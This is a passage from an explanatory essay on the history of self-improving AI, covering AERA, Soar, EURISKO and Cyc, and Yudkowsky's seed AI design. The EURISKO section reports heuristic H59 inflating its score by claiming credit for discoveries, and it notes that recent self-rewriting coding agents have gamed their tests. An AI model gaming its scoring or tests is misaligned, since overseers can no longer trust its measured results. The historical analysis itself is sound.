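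Both architectures also depend on knowledge that people supply. Before it observed anyone, S1 had commands for moving its hand, grabbing, releasing and pointing, and models of what these commands do. One of its goals was to please the interviewer, which counted as achieved when the interviewer said "thank you" or asked another question. Nivel and colleagues answer that no system can start from nothing, and that most of a working system's models would be learned. Soar starts with even less, since it can't solve any problem until someone adds rules. A general agent would need a great many rules, which is why the Cyc project set out to enter common sense by hand.

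AERA's designers acknowledge further limits. The system learns only from surprises, so it doesn't run experiments to fill gaps in its knowledge. It also has trouble with causes it can't observe. The designers planned to add a form of curiosity.

Nivel and colleagues also argue that Soar can't reason about its own operation and that it is unclear how it could improve in a goal-directed way. This seems too strong, because a substate contains a description of the impasse that produced it, and Laird presents this as a starting point for an agent to reason about its own reasoning. The criticism is fairer when applied to the decision procedure and chunking, which such reasoning can't change.

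### Hyperon and language-model agents

OpenCog Hyperon is a more recent framework for building general AI, and it makes programs much easier for other programs to rewrite. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) explains that the framework keeps its knowledge in the Atomspace, a network of nodes and links. Programs in its language, MeTTa, are part of the same network. For example, the network might contain the fact that a certain bus is a number 19, and a program that infers where number 19 buses go. A second program could search the network for the first one, as it would for the fact, and then rewrite the program it found.

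*Reflective Metagraph Rewriting as a Foundation for an AGI "Language of Thought"* (2021) describes the aim as letting knowledge transform itself in useful ways. MeTTa makes such changes easy to express but doesn't determine which ones are useful, so someone still has to supply a rule for accepting them.

By 2026, cognitive architectures had also become a source of ideas for the scaffolds around language models. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* uses Soar as its standard example of how to organise memory and decision-making. Soar's decision loop is fixed, but some language-model agents can edit their own scaffolds, including the decision loop.

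Fan and Lan (2026), in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, compare ten older architectures with modern agent software and 42 more specialised systems. They find that modern agents already have many of the older mechanisms, such as adaptive memory and ways to recover from failures, though developers often seem to have reinvented them. They don't find any modern agent in their sample with Soar's full sequence, in which a specific kind of impasse opens a separate substate and the solution becomes a rule. They don't assume that adding this sequence would improve today's agents, and propose experiments to test it. Their classification still needs an independent check.

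Other researchers have added language models to Soar itself, which could reduce the need for hand-written knowledge. *NL2GenSym* (2025) uses them to turn natural language into Soar rules. *CogRec* (2025), a recommendation system, queries a language model when it reaches an impasse, and chunking turns the answer into a permanent rule. The system doesn't have to repeat the query in similar cases, but a wrong answer may become permanent too. AERA's practice of scoring its models and deleting the unreliable ones would be a sensible addition.

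## AM, EURISKO and Cyc: a program that rewrote its own heuristics

Soar can't replace its chunking procedure, and AERA can't rewrite the code that builds its models. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, tried to remove this kind of limit in the late 1970s with EURISKO, a program that could edit many of its own rules for learning. He wrote it because his earlier program, AM (1976), had searched for new mathematical concepts with rules it couldn't change, and had run out of useful things to do. With Cyc, which he began in 1984, Lenat tried to supply the common sense that both programs lacked.

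### How AM found concepts

A *heuristic* is a rule of thumb that usually works but can fail. AM, Lenat's PhD project, started with 243 heuristics and about a hundred concepts from elementary set theory. With no particular problem to solve, it made new concepts out of old ones, looked for examples of them, and spent more time on those that its heuristics rated as interesting. One heuristic was to try a less restrictive version of a concept that had very few examples.

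AM defined each concept with a short program in Lisp. Lisp programs have the same form as the data they work on, so one program can easily edit another. *EURISKO*, Lenat's 1983 paper on the later program, gives the example of a "set of sets", whose definition checks that something is a set and that each of its elements is a set. AM could generalise this definition by replacing "set" with "list" throughout. The edited program recognises lists of lists, which is also a sensible concept, and AM could start looking for examples of it.

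In this way AM arrived at the natural numbers, the prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Lenat recognised these in AM's output and gave them their usual names.

AM then largely stopped making discoveries. As it built new concepts from earlier ones, their definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page of code, and small edits to code that long rarely produce anything useful. AM had also moved into number theory with heuristics suited to set theory, and it could not create new ones. When Lenat added some by hand, AM made a few more discoveries and then stalled again.

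### A heuristic as a record

The obvious remedy was to treat heuristics as another kind of concept and let the program experiment on them. Lenat started on this in 1976, and reports that "time after time, the results were terrible". Each heuristic consisted of an "if" part and a "then" part, many of them more than a page long. AM's editing methods worked on a line or two at a time, and changing one line of a long program usually broke it.

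Over the next six years Lenat split these long programs into small pieces. In EURISKO, a heuristic is a record with dozens of named *slots*, and each slot contains a little code or data with a known purpose. One of the records Lenat published is for a heuristic that deals with tests that hardly anything passes. Some of its slots, in plain English, are:

| Slot | Contents |
|---|---|
| If truly relevant | The test comes out true less than 5% as often as an average test |
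| If resources available | At least 10 seconds of processor time |
| Then add task | Look for broader versions of the test |
| Then modify slots | Lower the test's worth by 10% and that of narrower versions by 50%; raise that of broader versions by 20% |
| Worth | 600 |

The average piece of code in a slot shrank from 60 lines to 3, and simple edits began to produce valid heuristics. EURISKO could also add new kinds of slot, and did so about once for every seven heuristics it found.

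*Worth* is a number from 0 to 1000 that represents how useful a record has been. EURISKO raised or lowered it with experience and preferred heuristics with higher worth. Its acceptance rule therefore worked as a trial period, much like AERA's.

EURISKO divided its work into topics, such as games or number theory, and each topic had an *agenda*, a list of tasks ranked by the reasons for doing them. EURISKO chose a topic, took the top task from its agenda, and ran the heuristics that seemed relevant. It then recorded how long the task had taken and what it had produced, and other heuristics could use these records.

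### One rewrite, step by step

In Lenat's account, EURISKO had used a heuristic called H12 many times, which triggered another heuristic: if something has often succeeded, try to generalise it. The second heuristic put "generalise H12" on an agenda.

When EURISKO reached that task, it examined the slot that holds H12's preliminary test, a quick check of whether the heuristic might apply. The test joined several conditions with AND. Replacing AND with OR makes such a test easier to pass, so EURISKO made a copy, H12′, with that one change.

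H12′ passed its preliminary test much more often than H12 had, but the slower, more careful test that followed found it relevant no more often. The preliminary test wasn't noticeably faster either, so EURISKO deleted H12′.

EURISKO then wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake. One prohibited replacing AND with OR in any "if" slot of a heuristic, another prohibited generalising the preliminary test at all, and another prohibited changing the main connective in any slot. Most of these were too sweeping, so EURISKO followed each only some of the time and recorded the results. The rule about AND and OR survived, as did a variant of the rule about preliminary tests.

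In *The Nature of Heuristics*, Lenat calls heuristics "compiled hindsight", and the rule about AND and OR is a good example. It is also a small case of recursive self-improvement, because it made EURISKO's later searches for heuristics slightly more efficient.

EURISKO had much less success with the rest of its code. Lenat had made the main control loop editable too, but he reports that EURISKO's changes to it "always resulted in bugs". Lisp has a fast test, EQ, for whether two things are the same object in memory, and a slower one, EQUAL, for whether they have the same contents. EURISKO found that the two tests often give the same answer and began replacing EQUAL with EQ in its own code. Most of these replacements introduced bugs, but a few were improvements.

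### The Traveller tournaments

EURISKO's best-known success was in Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game based on the science-fiction game Traveller. Under more than a hundred pages of rules, each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. The fleets then fight, and their designs usually decide the battle. A ship has about 50 adjustable features, with around ten options for each, and a fleet can include up to a hundred different ships, so nobody could check every possible fleet.

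Lenat added 146 records describing the game, along with a conventional starting fleet of twenty large ships, each with one huge gun. EURISKO altered the fleet, simulated a battle between the old and new versions, and turned the differences between winner and loser into possible design rules. If several rules could explain a win, it built new fleets that followed one rule and broke the others. Its changes were random at first, but the design rules soon guided them. One very general rule was to choose a nearly extreme option in almost every design decision.

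The fleet that Lenat took to the 1981 national tournament had 96 ships. Seventy-five were of one type, slow and heavily armoured, with many small missile weapons. *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*, a forum post by collins355 that lists the whole fleet, gives their hull type as "buffered planetoid". Most opponents had brought about twenty large ships. In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire destroyed about 15 of EURISKO's ships and 5 of the opponent's, leaving 81 against 15. After four exchanges, EURISKO had 46 ships left and the opponent had 1.

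The fleet also included a tiny ship that hardly any weapon could hit. EURISKO had found this design by accident, when the enemy destroyed all of an otherwise terrible fleet except a lifeboat. In the final, Lenat pointed out that if he were losing, he could leave his fast ship in front, withdraw the others for repairs, and effectively start the battle again. His opponent did some calculations and surrendered.

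The organisers changed the rules for 1982 and, among other things, banned repairs. Many of EURISKO's designs became illegal or useless, but most of its general rules about the game still held. It won again with a new fleet made up mainly of very fast ships with no armour. Lenat's account does not include the popular story that this fleet won by destroying its own damaged ships. White_Flame, in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, calls the program's retirement after the two wins "semi-voluntary".

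Lenat acknowledges that EURISKO had found loopholes in the rules, not principles of naval warfare. Under the 1981 rules, for example, when a ship's crew was hit, its number fell to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed a crew of 99 and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100 people, enough for the ship to fight as before. Lenat thought EURISKO's lack of common sense helped, because the other players designed fleets that would have been reasonable in real life.

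A document from the tournament's side supports the outline of this story. In *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, a draft found among Lenat's files, Housman (1982) notes that the "Rocks" won in 1981, although many had expected the wedge-shaped "Star Destroyers" to win. But Lenat also mentions that the runner-up that year had a similar, less extreme fleet, so at least one person had found some of the same weaknesses in the rules without EURISKO.

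### Who won?

Lenat told the journalist George Johnson that he "never did actually play Traveller by hand," but he took a large part in the search. EURISKO ran for about 1,300 hours, mostly overnight, and each morning Lenat deleted heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he understood and liked. He credited the win about 60% to himself and 40% to EURISKO, and thought neither could have won alone.

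According to Lenat, EURISKO came up with all the innovative designs and identified most of them as important. He identified the rest, and caught errors that the program would have taken far too long to correct. The 60/40 split is his own estimate, and he doesn't report a run without his morning selections for comparison. The tournaments are therefore good evidence that a person and a self-editing program can do well together, but little evidence of how far EURISKO would have got by itself.

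EURISKO's results in other fields were mixed. In 500 hours of mathematics it considered about a thousand new concepts, 200 of which proved interesting. They included 11 valuable heuristics, but no powerful ones specific to set theory or number theory. It did better at designing three-dimensional computer chips, where it found a simple device that performs two logical operations at once. Lenat concluded that automated discovery works best where few people have explored the field and a program can test its ideas by simulation. Both conditions held for Traveller and chip design.

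### The heuristic that took the credit

One of the first heuristics that EURISKO wrote, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999. Lenat and his colleagues were excited, but they couldn't see what made it so valuable. After watching it run, they found that whenever EURISKO made a promising new conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. EURISKO then rewarded it for the discovery.

EURISKO tried many heuristics and kept those with a high worth. Worth was supposed to measure usefulness, but any heuristic could alter the records that determined it, and adding a name to a list was an easy way to get a high worth. This explains the behavior without assuming any intention to cheat.

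Lenat found this kind of trick very hard to prevent because heuristics had full access to EURISKO's code and could have altered any safeguard he added. EURISKO had started as an attempt to make nearly everything editable, but he eventually protected a small "meta-level" of code from changes by the rest of the program.

Locking the scoring code stops a heuristic from changing its score directly, but it doesn't make the score a good measure of usefulness. Some recent coding agents that rewrite themselves have also gamed their tests.

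Another, stranger heuristic was to delete every heuristic that EURISKO had written itself. EURISKO had written this one too, and Lenat calls it lucky that this was one of the first the program deleted.

### What did the work?

Ritchie and Hanna (1984) argue that AI researchers too often build impressive programs without making the theory behind them clear, so others have nothing stable to build on. Their main example is AM, Lenat's first program. Lenat's thesis described AM's heuristics in English, with phrases such as "not very often", and left out much of the code that gave these phrases a precise meaning. Readers couldn't tell whether AM's success came from the heuristics or from details that Lenat hadn't described.

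Lenat agreed with their general point and admitted some sloppiness. He conceded that the 243 heuristics in the thesis were more like 150 in the program, because he had merged some into large blocks of code. He maintained that AM's control loop was as simple as he had said and that only the rules were complicated, but this is a weak defence, since the rules were what he had left vague.

Lenat later gave a fuller and different explanation of AM's success in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, written with the computer scientist John Seely Brown. The paper attributes much of that success to the close relationship between Lisp and mathematics. Many important mathematical concepts are very short programs in Lisp, so a program that makes small edits to short Lisp programs will often hit on another important concept. Lenat and Brown also acknowledge that the code for ideas such as "similar to"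 and "not often" contained a lot of knowledge about mathematics, which Lenat had put there without noticing.

This fits the history of EURISKO well. The same editing methods failed on heuristics written as long programs and worked on heuristics split into slots. But Lenat changed much else over those six years, so the comparison isn't controlled. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a success for its behaviour but a methodological failure, because nobody had done the follow-up studies to find out why it worked. One such study would keep AM's Lisp edits but choose among them at random. If AM still found the prime numbers, the heuristics couldn't have mattered much.

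Lenat's explanation also makes the programs less promising as a route to general intelligence. If a good representation does most of the work, then a program that enters a new field needs a new representation, and Lenat had supplied most of EURISKO's himself. Its ability to invent slots was a start on this problem, but he reports that it rarely invented them for a new field. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, remarks that AM had seemed to bring super-intelligent machines to the doorstep, but no generation of automated mathematicians followed. (Yudkowsky would later draw on EURISKO when he designed a seed AI.)

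For decades nobody could check any of this against the code, and Lenat said he had kept no copies. After he died in August 2023, the archive of Stanford's AI laboratory lifted the password protection on his old files. That November, White_Flame, a Lisp programmer, found both programs there by searching for file names mentioned in Lenat's thesis. *EURISKO*, seveno4's code repository, has instructions for running the program on a modern version of the old Lisp system, and White_Flame reports that it needed almost no changes.

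The recovered code shows that EURISKO was a real, working program, which some people had come to doubt. The code doesn't yet show what made the program successful. The files come from Lenat's Stanford account, but he ran the tournament search on Xerox computers, so the recovered version may not match the one that won. Running the code also can't reproduce the choices he made each morning.

### Cyc

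A lack of common sense may have helped EURISKO exploit the rules of a game, but Lenat came to think that it would stop a discovery program from getting far in the real world. A person with a new problem can draw analogies with thousands of familiar things, whereas AM and EURISKO had very little to draw on. According to White_Flame, Lenat originally intended Cyc to provide EURISKO with common-sense knowledge.

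Cyc stores common sense as statements in formal logic, such as that people can't be in two places at once, and derives further facts from them. One general statement can replace a huge number of specific ones. Suppose people have entered 10,000 rules of biological classification. They could add about a hundred million more, such as "no mouse is a moose". Or they could add a single rule, that two groups have no members in common unless one is known to include the other, and let Cyc work out the rest.

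Cyc still took a great deal of work. In *CYC* (1995), Lenat reports that the project had taken a hundred person-years by then, and that his team had written about a million statements by hand, covering roughly 100,000 concepts. In *Cyc*, an essay on the project's history, Liu puts the total after forty years at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and 200 million dollars, or nearly seven dollars a rule.

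Lenat planned for hand-entered knowledge to prime a "knowledge pump", after which Cyc would learn by reading ordinary text and carrying out its own scientific experiments, according to a summary by Liu quoted in *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025). He repeatedly predicted that this was close, but it never happened. Cyc's totals work out at about 10,000 statements per person-year up to 1995 and 15,000 over the whole project. The two counts may not be strictly comparable, but if Cyc had started to learn most of its knowledge by itself, the second number should be far higher.

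Cyc did find commercial uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project with the Cleveland Clinic in which doctors could type a request for patients with a particular complication after heart surgery. Cyc was supposed to find suitable candidates for a study and explain why it chose each one. This is useful, but a good medical database with a purpose-built search program might do the same job, so it isn't strong evidence that Cyc had general common sense.

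Liu concludes that Cyc failed, having shown no evidence of general intelligence, and that the secrecy of Cycorp, the company Lenat founded to develop it, made matters worse. The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram is kinder. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023), he calls Cyc "a magnificent experiment", though he never managed to use it himself. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in the obituary *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, praises Lenat as the first person to try really hard to make AI based on explicit symbols work.

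These judgements are compatible, since an experiment can be worth doing and still have a negative result. Cyc is probably the most thorough test so far of Dreyfus's claim that nobody can write human skill down as rules. The result favours Dreyfus but doesn't prove him right. Outsiders had little chance to find out what Cyc could do, and its supporters could always say that it needed more knowledge.

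Lenat still thought Cyc had something to offer. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), which appeared a month before Lenat's death, he and Marcus argue that language models produce answers that are plausible but not necessarily correct, and that nobody can easily trace how the models reached them. They propose combining such models with a system like Cyc, which can give its reasoning step by step. A logical system can check an answer only if someone has correctly translated both the answer and the relevant facts into logic. Language models could do much of that translation, but their mistakes would then get into the checker.

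## Yudkowsky's design for a seed AI, 1998–2002

Lenat moved on to Cyc, and hardly anyone reused the self-editing heuristics from EURISKO. Yudkowsky thought this was typical of AI researchers, who tried one idea at a time and dropped it when it turned out not to be the secret of intelligence. Between 1998 and 2002 he worked on a design for a program that would combine many ideas and gradually take over its own development.

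Yudkowsky (1998) announced the first version of "Coding a Transhuman AI" in a mailing-list message, when it was about half finished and already 210 kilobytes long. Yudkowsky (2000) announced version 2.0a in another message, declaring that "the theory of general intelligence has arrived". "General Intelligence and Seed AI" followed in 2001. "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence", written in 2002 and published in a book in 2007, gives the design in its most finished form.

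### Physics envy

Yudkowsky uses "physics envy" for the hope that one simple principle will explain intelligence, as one simple law has often explained many complicated events in physics. A researcher decides that minds work by deduction, or that parallelism is what matters about brains, and expects everything else to follow. Yudkowsky thinks intelligence is more like a body, in which most organs exist to serve other organs. The heart doesn't help with any particular task, but a person can't live without one.

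He also thinks researchers tend to program the results of thinking and leave out the processes that produce them. Suppose a team doesn't know how a computer adds, and tries to build an adding machine out of facts such as 21 + 16 = 37. The machine would need about 18 billion billion facts to cover every pair of 32-bit numbers. The team might conclude that addition takes an enormous amount of common sense, when a few rules for combining bits would be enough. Similarly, someone who can picture two cars on a road can work out that the one in front is nearer the next town without having memorised that fact.

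This is a good description of what went wrong with projects like Cyc, if Yudkowsky is right about the cause. He admits that the comparison is somewhat unfair and doesn't prove that AI researchers made the same mistake.

The case against a single key to intelligence looks weaker now than it did in 2002. Yudkowsky allowed that neural networks could learn any problem that was smooth enough for the available computing power, but he called them "generically intelligent" rather than generally intelligent. Language models come from a fairly simple training procedure, and they are far more general than his description would suggest. In Yudkowsky's defence, a trained network may well contain many specialised subsystems, just as evolution, a simple process, produced a complicated brain. But that would mean designers can leave the subsystems to the training procedure, whereas his design depends on people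 working out what the subsystems are.

### Five levels and a red billiard ball

Yudkowsky divides a mind into five levels, each of which uses the one below. He would start an AI in a small simulated world, for example one of billiard balls. Several of his examples form a single story about such a world.

*Code*, the lowest level, consists of the program's functions and data structures. In the billiard world, the data might include each ball's position, speed, size and colour. Programmers work directly on this level, and Yudkowsky thinks their most important skill is "knowing what not to program".

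*Sensory modalities* are senses, such as vision. A modality picks out features in layers, from the colour of a single ball up to a group of balls that move together. Its main function is to recognise a thing as the same when it looks different, as people recognise a tilted chess pawn. Yudkowsky takes this idea from the psychologist Roger Shepard's work on colour. Measurements under 622 natural lighting conditions showed that daylight varies in only three ways. Three kinds of colour receptor are just enough to correct for this, so a lemon looks yellow at noon and at sunset. They are too few to tell all natural surfaces apart, because those differ in about five to seven independent ways.

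The modalities in Yudkowsky's design also work in reverse, so the AI can picture a ball that isn't there. He acknowledges that such a mechanism is consistent with the findings of neuroscience but not established by them.

*Concepts* come from experience. Suppose the AI has to choose a ball that opens a lock, and only red ones work. After some attempts, the colours of the balls that worked form a tight cluster compared with the colours of all the balls. The AI can store the centre and spread of this cluster as its concept of red. To check whether a new ball is red, it compares the ball's colour with the cluster. To imagine a red ball, it sets the imagined ball's colour to the centre.

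*Thoughts* combine concepts to change what the AI is picturing. If every red ball so far has been very large, the AI may come to believe that red balls are very large. It should then picture a large ball whenever it imagines a red one, and notice a conflict when it sees a small red one.

*Deliberation* is a series of thoughts that solves a problem. The small red ball raises the question of why it isn't gigantic, and that question leads to possible answers. The AI might check whether its concept of red is too broad, or plan to look at more red balls. If it finds no answer, it can note the unanswered question and move on.

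In short, the programmer builds the modalities, the AI learns the concepts, and it invents its thoughts as it needs them.

The concept of red is easy for the AI because its sensory system already detects colour. The concept of five is harder if that system doesn't count objects. In Yudkowsky's account, the AI remembers one group of five objects and pairs them with the objects in a new group. If none are left over in either group, the new group also has five.

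A programmer could write a counting routine much faster, but it would count only the things she had in mind, and the AI couldn't easily adapt it. It might count balls but not groups of balls or the AI's own thoughts. The pairing procedure has separate steps, and as with EURISKO's slots, changing one often gives another useful concept. If the AI allows leftovers in the new group, it gets "five or more", and if it allows them in the remembered group, it gets "five or fewer". (Yudkowsky reverses these two.)

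Yudkowsky would teach the AI the concept of five with a game in which it has to pass ten gates in a row. At each gate, the AI faces four groups of balls and chooses one by pushing a ball of its own against the button beside that group. The group of five is always correct. Random guessing would succeed about once in a million attempts.

The AI could still pass without learning the concept of five. If each ball takes about the same time to process, the AI may learn to pick "things-it-takes-about-20-milliseconds-to-understand". Yudkowsky notes that psychologists had a similar problem with infants, who seemed to respond to the number of objects in a picture but were actually responding to the total length of the objects' outlines. He thinks the game may have to be quite complicated before five is the simplest concept that works.

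### Four bindings between a model and reality

A programmer can label a piece of data "hamburger" and then believe that the program knows about hamburgers, although it can only recognise the word when someone types it. To separate real knowledge from this kind of labelling, Yudkowsky describes four increasingly strong *bindings* between a model and what it represents:

- *Sensory:* something in the model corresponds to something in the world, as when a stored position matches the position of a ball.
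- *Predictive:* the AI can use the model to predict what it will sense next, such as where the ball will stop.
- *Decisive:* the AI can predict the results of several given actions, such as three possible shots, and choose the best.
- *Manipulative:* the AI can start from the result it wants and invent actions that lead to it.

A sensory binding is weak evidence of knowledge because the correspondence may exist only in the programmer's mind, whereas predictions and choices are harder to fake.

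The step from decisive to manipulative matters because an AI can compare all its options only when there are few of them. If it can aim a shot in steps of a thousandth of a degree, it has 360,000 directions to choose from, and about 47 quadrillion combinations for a series of three shots. With that many options, it has to reason backwards from where it wants the ball to end up, or find some other pattern that makes the search manageable.

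The same bindings can connect an AI to a model of itself. Yudkowsky imagines an AI called Aisa that notices when it uses a certain heuristic and learns to predict the results. If Aisa then gives more computing time to a process because that process tends to produce useful thoughts, its model of itself has a manipulative binding. AERA did something like this when it used records of its own operation to adjust some of its settings. A seed AI would need to do this at every level of itself, down to its code.

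### Why a seed AI needs intelligence to start from

Yudkowsky doesn't present self-improvement as a shortcut to general intelligence, because an AI that understands complex systems poorly, including itself, will struggle to improve its own design. He wants people to first build a crude but complete mind, which would therefore begin by improving small parts of itself, using simple performance measures that the programmers supply. Even this could be useful, because an AI needn't get bored with small adjustments as programmers do.

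Yudkowsky expects larger benefits later, because an intelligent designer can revise the foundations of a system, which evolution mostly can't. For example, the genetic code has 64 three-letter "words" but uses them for only 20 amino acids and a stop signal. Giving one of the spare words a new meaning could make new kinds of protein possible, but that word already occurs throughout the genome, so the change would be fatal unless millions of other changes happened at once. A seed AI could redesign its lower levels to suit the higher ones.

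Yudkowsky adds that an AI with roughly human intelligence should be able to improve its own source code, since people have already solved that programming problem. Hall's point about chimpanzees limits how much this argument proves.

#### Weak and strong self-improvement

Yudkowsky separates the process that makes improvements from the material it works on. In *weak* self-improvement, the material accumulates and makes further additions easier, but the process stays about the same. His main example is human culture. In a mailing-list post, he points out that people have accumulated a great deal of knowledge without altering the hardware of human intelligence. He describes human evolution in much the same way: genetic changes made further changes possible, but natural selection itself did not improve.

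Self-improvement is *strong* when it is recursive, meaning that a system's changes to itself also improve the process that makes those changes. By this standard, AERA and Soar are weakly self-improving, because the code they learn with stays fixed. EURISKO is harder to classify, because it could improve its heuristics but rarely the rest of its code.

Strong self-improvement may still achieve little. Suppose an AI speeds up its own memory search. It can now think a little better, and may find a second improvement to the search that it missed the first time. But if memory search is the only part it understands, it will soon run out of such improvements, and the programmers will still do nearly all the useful work. More such improvements become possible as the AI takes over the work on more of its own parts.

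Culture has grown roughly exponentially, but Yudkowsky warns against assuming that a seed AI would do the same. Unlike culture, which started with a powerful and constant intelligence, a seed AI would start with a weak one that changes, so its progress could be slower than exponential at first and faster later.

### A sense for code

People have no sense for code, so they have to reason about it abstractly. The Foresight Institute's *singularity and the codic cortex* compares them to an artist who draws one pixel at a time. Yudkowsky proposed giving the AI a "codic cortex", a sensory modality that does for code what the visual cortex does for images. It would start with a simple teaching language and end with the machine code of the AI's own hardware. With this sense, the AI might become a better programmer than any human before it reached human-level general intelligence.

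In the mailing-list message *What is a codic cortex?*, Yudkowsky (2000) explains that a codic cortex would notice small features of code, then larger features made out of them. It would also work in the other direction to let the AI visualise code. He didn't mean a program that writes other programs, and he left the job of turning goals into designs to higher-level thought.

Yudkowsky suggests testing the idea on two programs for the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. The recursive program finds a number by calling itself to get the two before it. The iterative program starts at the beginning and keeps adding the last two numbers. A person who had never seen either program would probably have to work through both to learn that they give the same results. An AI with a sense for code should perceive them as the same thing, like the chess pawn in two positions.

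No program can determine for every possible pair of programs whether they do the same thing. Yudkowsky's idea avoids this mathematical limit because he doesn't want the code sense to work on all possible code. Human vision is good at natural scenes and nearly useless on random dots, and he would see a code sense that worked equally well on all code as a sign of bad design.

The Fibonacci test leaves out speed, which matters for self-improvement. To find the 40th number, a simple recursive program makes more than 300 million calls to itself, while the iterative one needs about 40 additions. To improve its own code, an AI has to recognize both that the two programs give the same results and that one is much slower. Yudkowsky doesn't specify which features of code would let it recognize either.

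### The scales of progress

A system can change its own code without being much of a seed AI, so Yudkowsky sets out separate scales for how well an AI understands code, what kind of self-improvement it can do, and how much of its own development it does. Each scale has four stages, which he calls epochs.

| Stage | Understanding of code | Kind of self-improvement | Share of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
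| 1 | Changes code without changing the algorithm | Applies fixed routines until they find nothing more to improve | Adds no more than an ordinary optimizing compiler |
| 2 | Changes algorithms using simple beliefs about what the code is for | Searches for changes, with steeply rising cost and a limited range of possible results | Improves a few components, but doesn't noticeably speed up the project |
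| 3 | Connects simple measures of usefulness to particular algorithms, so it can invent and test new ones | Nearly always has many improvements in view, but only the programmers' work opens up new kinds | Does a significant amount, while the programmers' creativity drives nearly all overall progress |
| 4 | Connects the idea of intelligence to its own thinking and source code, so it can invent and add a new mental process | Sometimes makes itself clever enough to see new kinds of improvement | Makes the same kinds of improvement as the programmers, who are still better at it or have more time |

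A *stack*, a list in which the last item added is the first one removed, illustrates stage 2 in the first column. Programmers can build a stack in several ways, and an AI at this stage would understand what those ways have in common. In 2002 Yudkowsky thought no existing AI could work this out for itself.

An AI can be at different stages on different scales. One that does a large share of the programming might still depend on people for every new kind of improvement, which would put it at stage 3 in the last two columns. Yudkowsky also notes, at both of the higher stages of understanding, that an AI able to invent an algorithm won't necessarily invent a good one.

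The scales are better for describing a system than for measuring one, because two people could easily disagree about whether an AI's contribution is "significant" or whether an improvement is of a new kind. The last column ends with the programmers still in the lead, although Yudkowsky expected the AI to dominate later. His fourth scale, for overall intelligence, runs from single-purpose tools to "infrahuman" AI, whose intelligence is like a person's in basic character but much weaker.

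### The design as engineering

Yudkowsky is most specific about simple concepts and how to teach them. A programmer could implement his cluster for red in an afternoon and build the four-button game without much trouble. He also gives an order in which an AI might learn the ideas it needs to understand the number five, starting with the fact that objects don't appear or vanish.

Most of the rest is a list of requirements. Yudkowsky wants one representation of a concept that the AI can learn from experience, recognise in what it senses, use to change a mental image, and combine with other concepts. To show how hard combining concepts is, he asks the reader to picture a triangular light bulb. He saw a pyramid with rounded edges, and thinks his mind rejected a flat triangle because bulbs are solid, and sharp edges because sharp glass is dangerous. No cluster of colours could do anything like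 this. He calls meeting all these requirements at once "the fundamental challenge" and leaves it unsolved.

Yudkowsky is also vague about how the AI would choose its next thought. Some processes would suggest thoughts and others would select the interesting ones, but he gives no algorithm for either. He expects that comparing what the AI is picturing with everything it has learned could take more computing power than any other part of the system. He suggests storing similar memories together so that the AI can find them quickly, but doesn't estimate whether this would reduce the computation enough to be practical.

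Some pieces of the design had working precedents. Copycat, a program by Melanie Mitchell and Douglas Hofstadter, solved analogies between strings of letters and paired things off the way Yudkowsky's account of the concept "five" requires. However, Copycat had a fixed set of concepts, so it offers no evidence that the hardest part of the design, learning new concepts, would work.

Yudkowsky also doesn't give a rule the AI could use to accept or reject changes to itself. In the early stages, the programmers would use performance measures to choose which changes to keep. Later the AI would presumably rely on its own judgement, but Yudkowsky doesn't explain how it would test a new way of thinking, or what it would do if a change damaged that judgement. This can go wrong even in a simple system. In EURISKO, the heuristic H59 got a high score by claiming credit for other heuristics' discoveries.

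These gaps matter more because the design never led to a working system. In June 1999 someone on the mailing list asked Yudkowsky whether he had started building it. He answered that he first had to make sure there would be an Internet capable of running it and programmers capable of writing it. His strategy document, *The Plan to Singularity*, set a target date of 2010, and he later added that version 2 of the design might allow a project to succeed with fewer resources than he had thought. Nearly everything in the design above the level of code remained untested. In the 2002 paper, for example, he describes how an AI might get itself out of a logical paradox, then remarks that "we won't know whether it really works this way until we try it".

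The design is still useful as a list of what a self-improving system needs, though a team of programmers could not have carried it out as a plan. Its distinction between weak and strong self-improvement also applies to systems with very different designs.

### Yudkowsky's later views

In July 2006, Yudkowsky wrote in a reply to the computer scientist Eric Baum that many of his opinions had changed since 2002. He still thought his paper from that year was "a decent hypothesis" about how human general intelligence evolved, which is a much smaller claim than a theory of how to build one. He also said he would no longer resort to the word "complexity" as he had in 2002, when he used it for nearly everything a mind needs.

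His view of safety changed sooner. The contents list of the 1998 version includes a section called "The Prime Directive: No Asimov Laws", a reference to the built-in rules robots follow in Isaac Asimov's stories. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) treats benevolence as something people have to design into an AI's goals and architecture. In the 2002 paper, he sets moral reasoning aside for lack of space but insists that nobody should pursue general intelligence without it.

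By 2004, Yudkowsky thought there was no point in building a self-improving AI without something good for it to do. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed a new answer to what that should be. He expected the document to become badly out of date soon, and later noted that this had taken two days. In autobiographical essays from 2008, he wrote that he had made a serious mistake in the 1990s by believing that a sufficiently intelligent machine would be moral without anyone designing it to be.

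## AIXI: general intelligence defined by an equation

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed a short, exact definition of general intelligence in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), while Yudkowsky was accusing other researchers of "physics envy". The definition is an agent, AIXI, whose every action is determined by a single equation.

In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) expects any model of human intelligence to be messy, but he thinks ideally rational behaviour could be simple to define even if its results are complicated. For example, repeating the simple rule z → z² + c produces endlessly detailed fractal pictures. He compares the status of his theory to that of string theory in physics.

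### Building the equation

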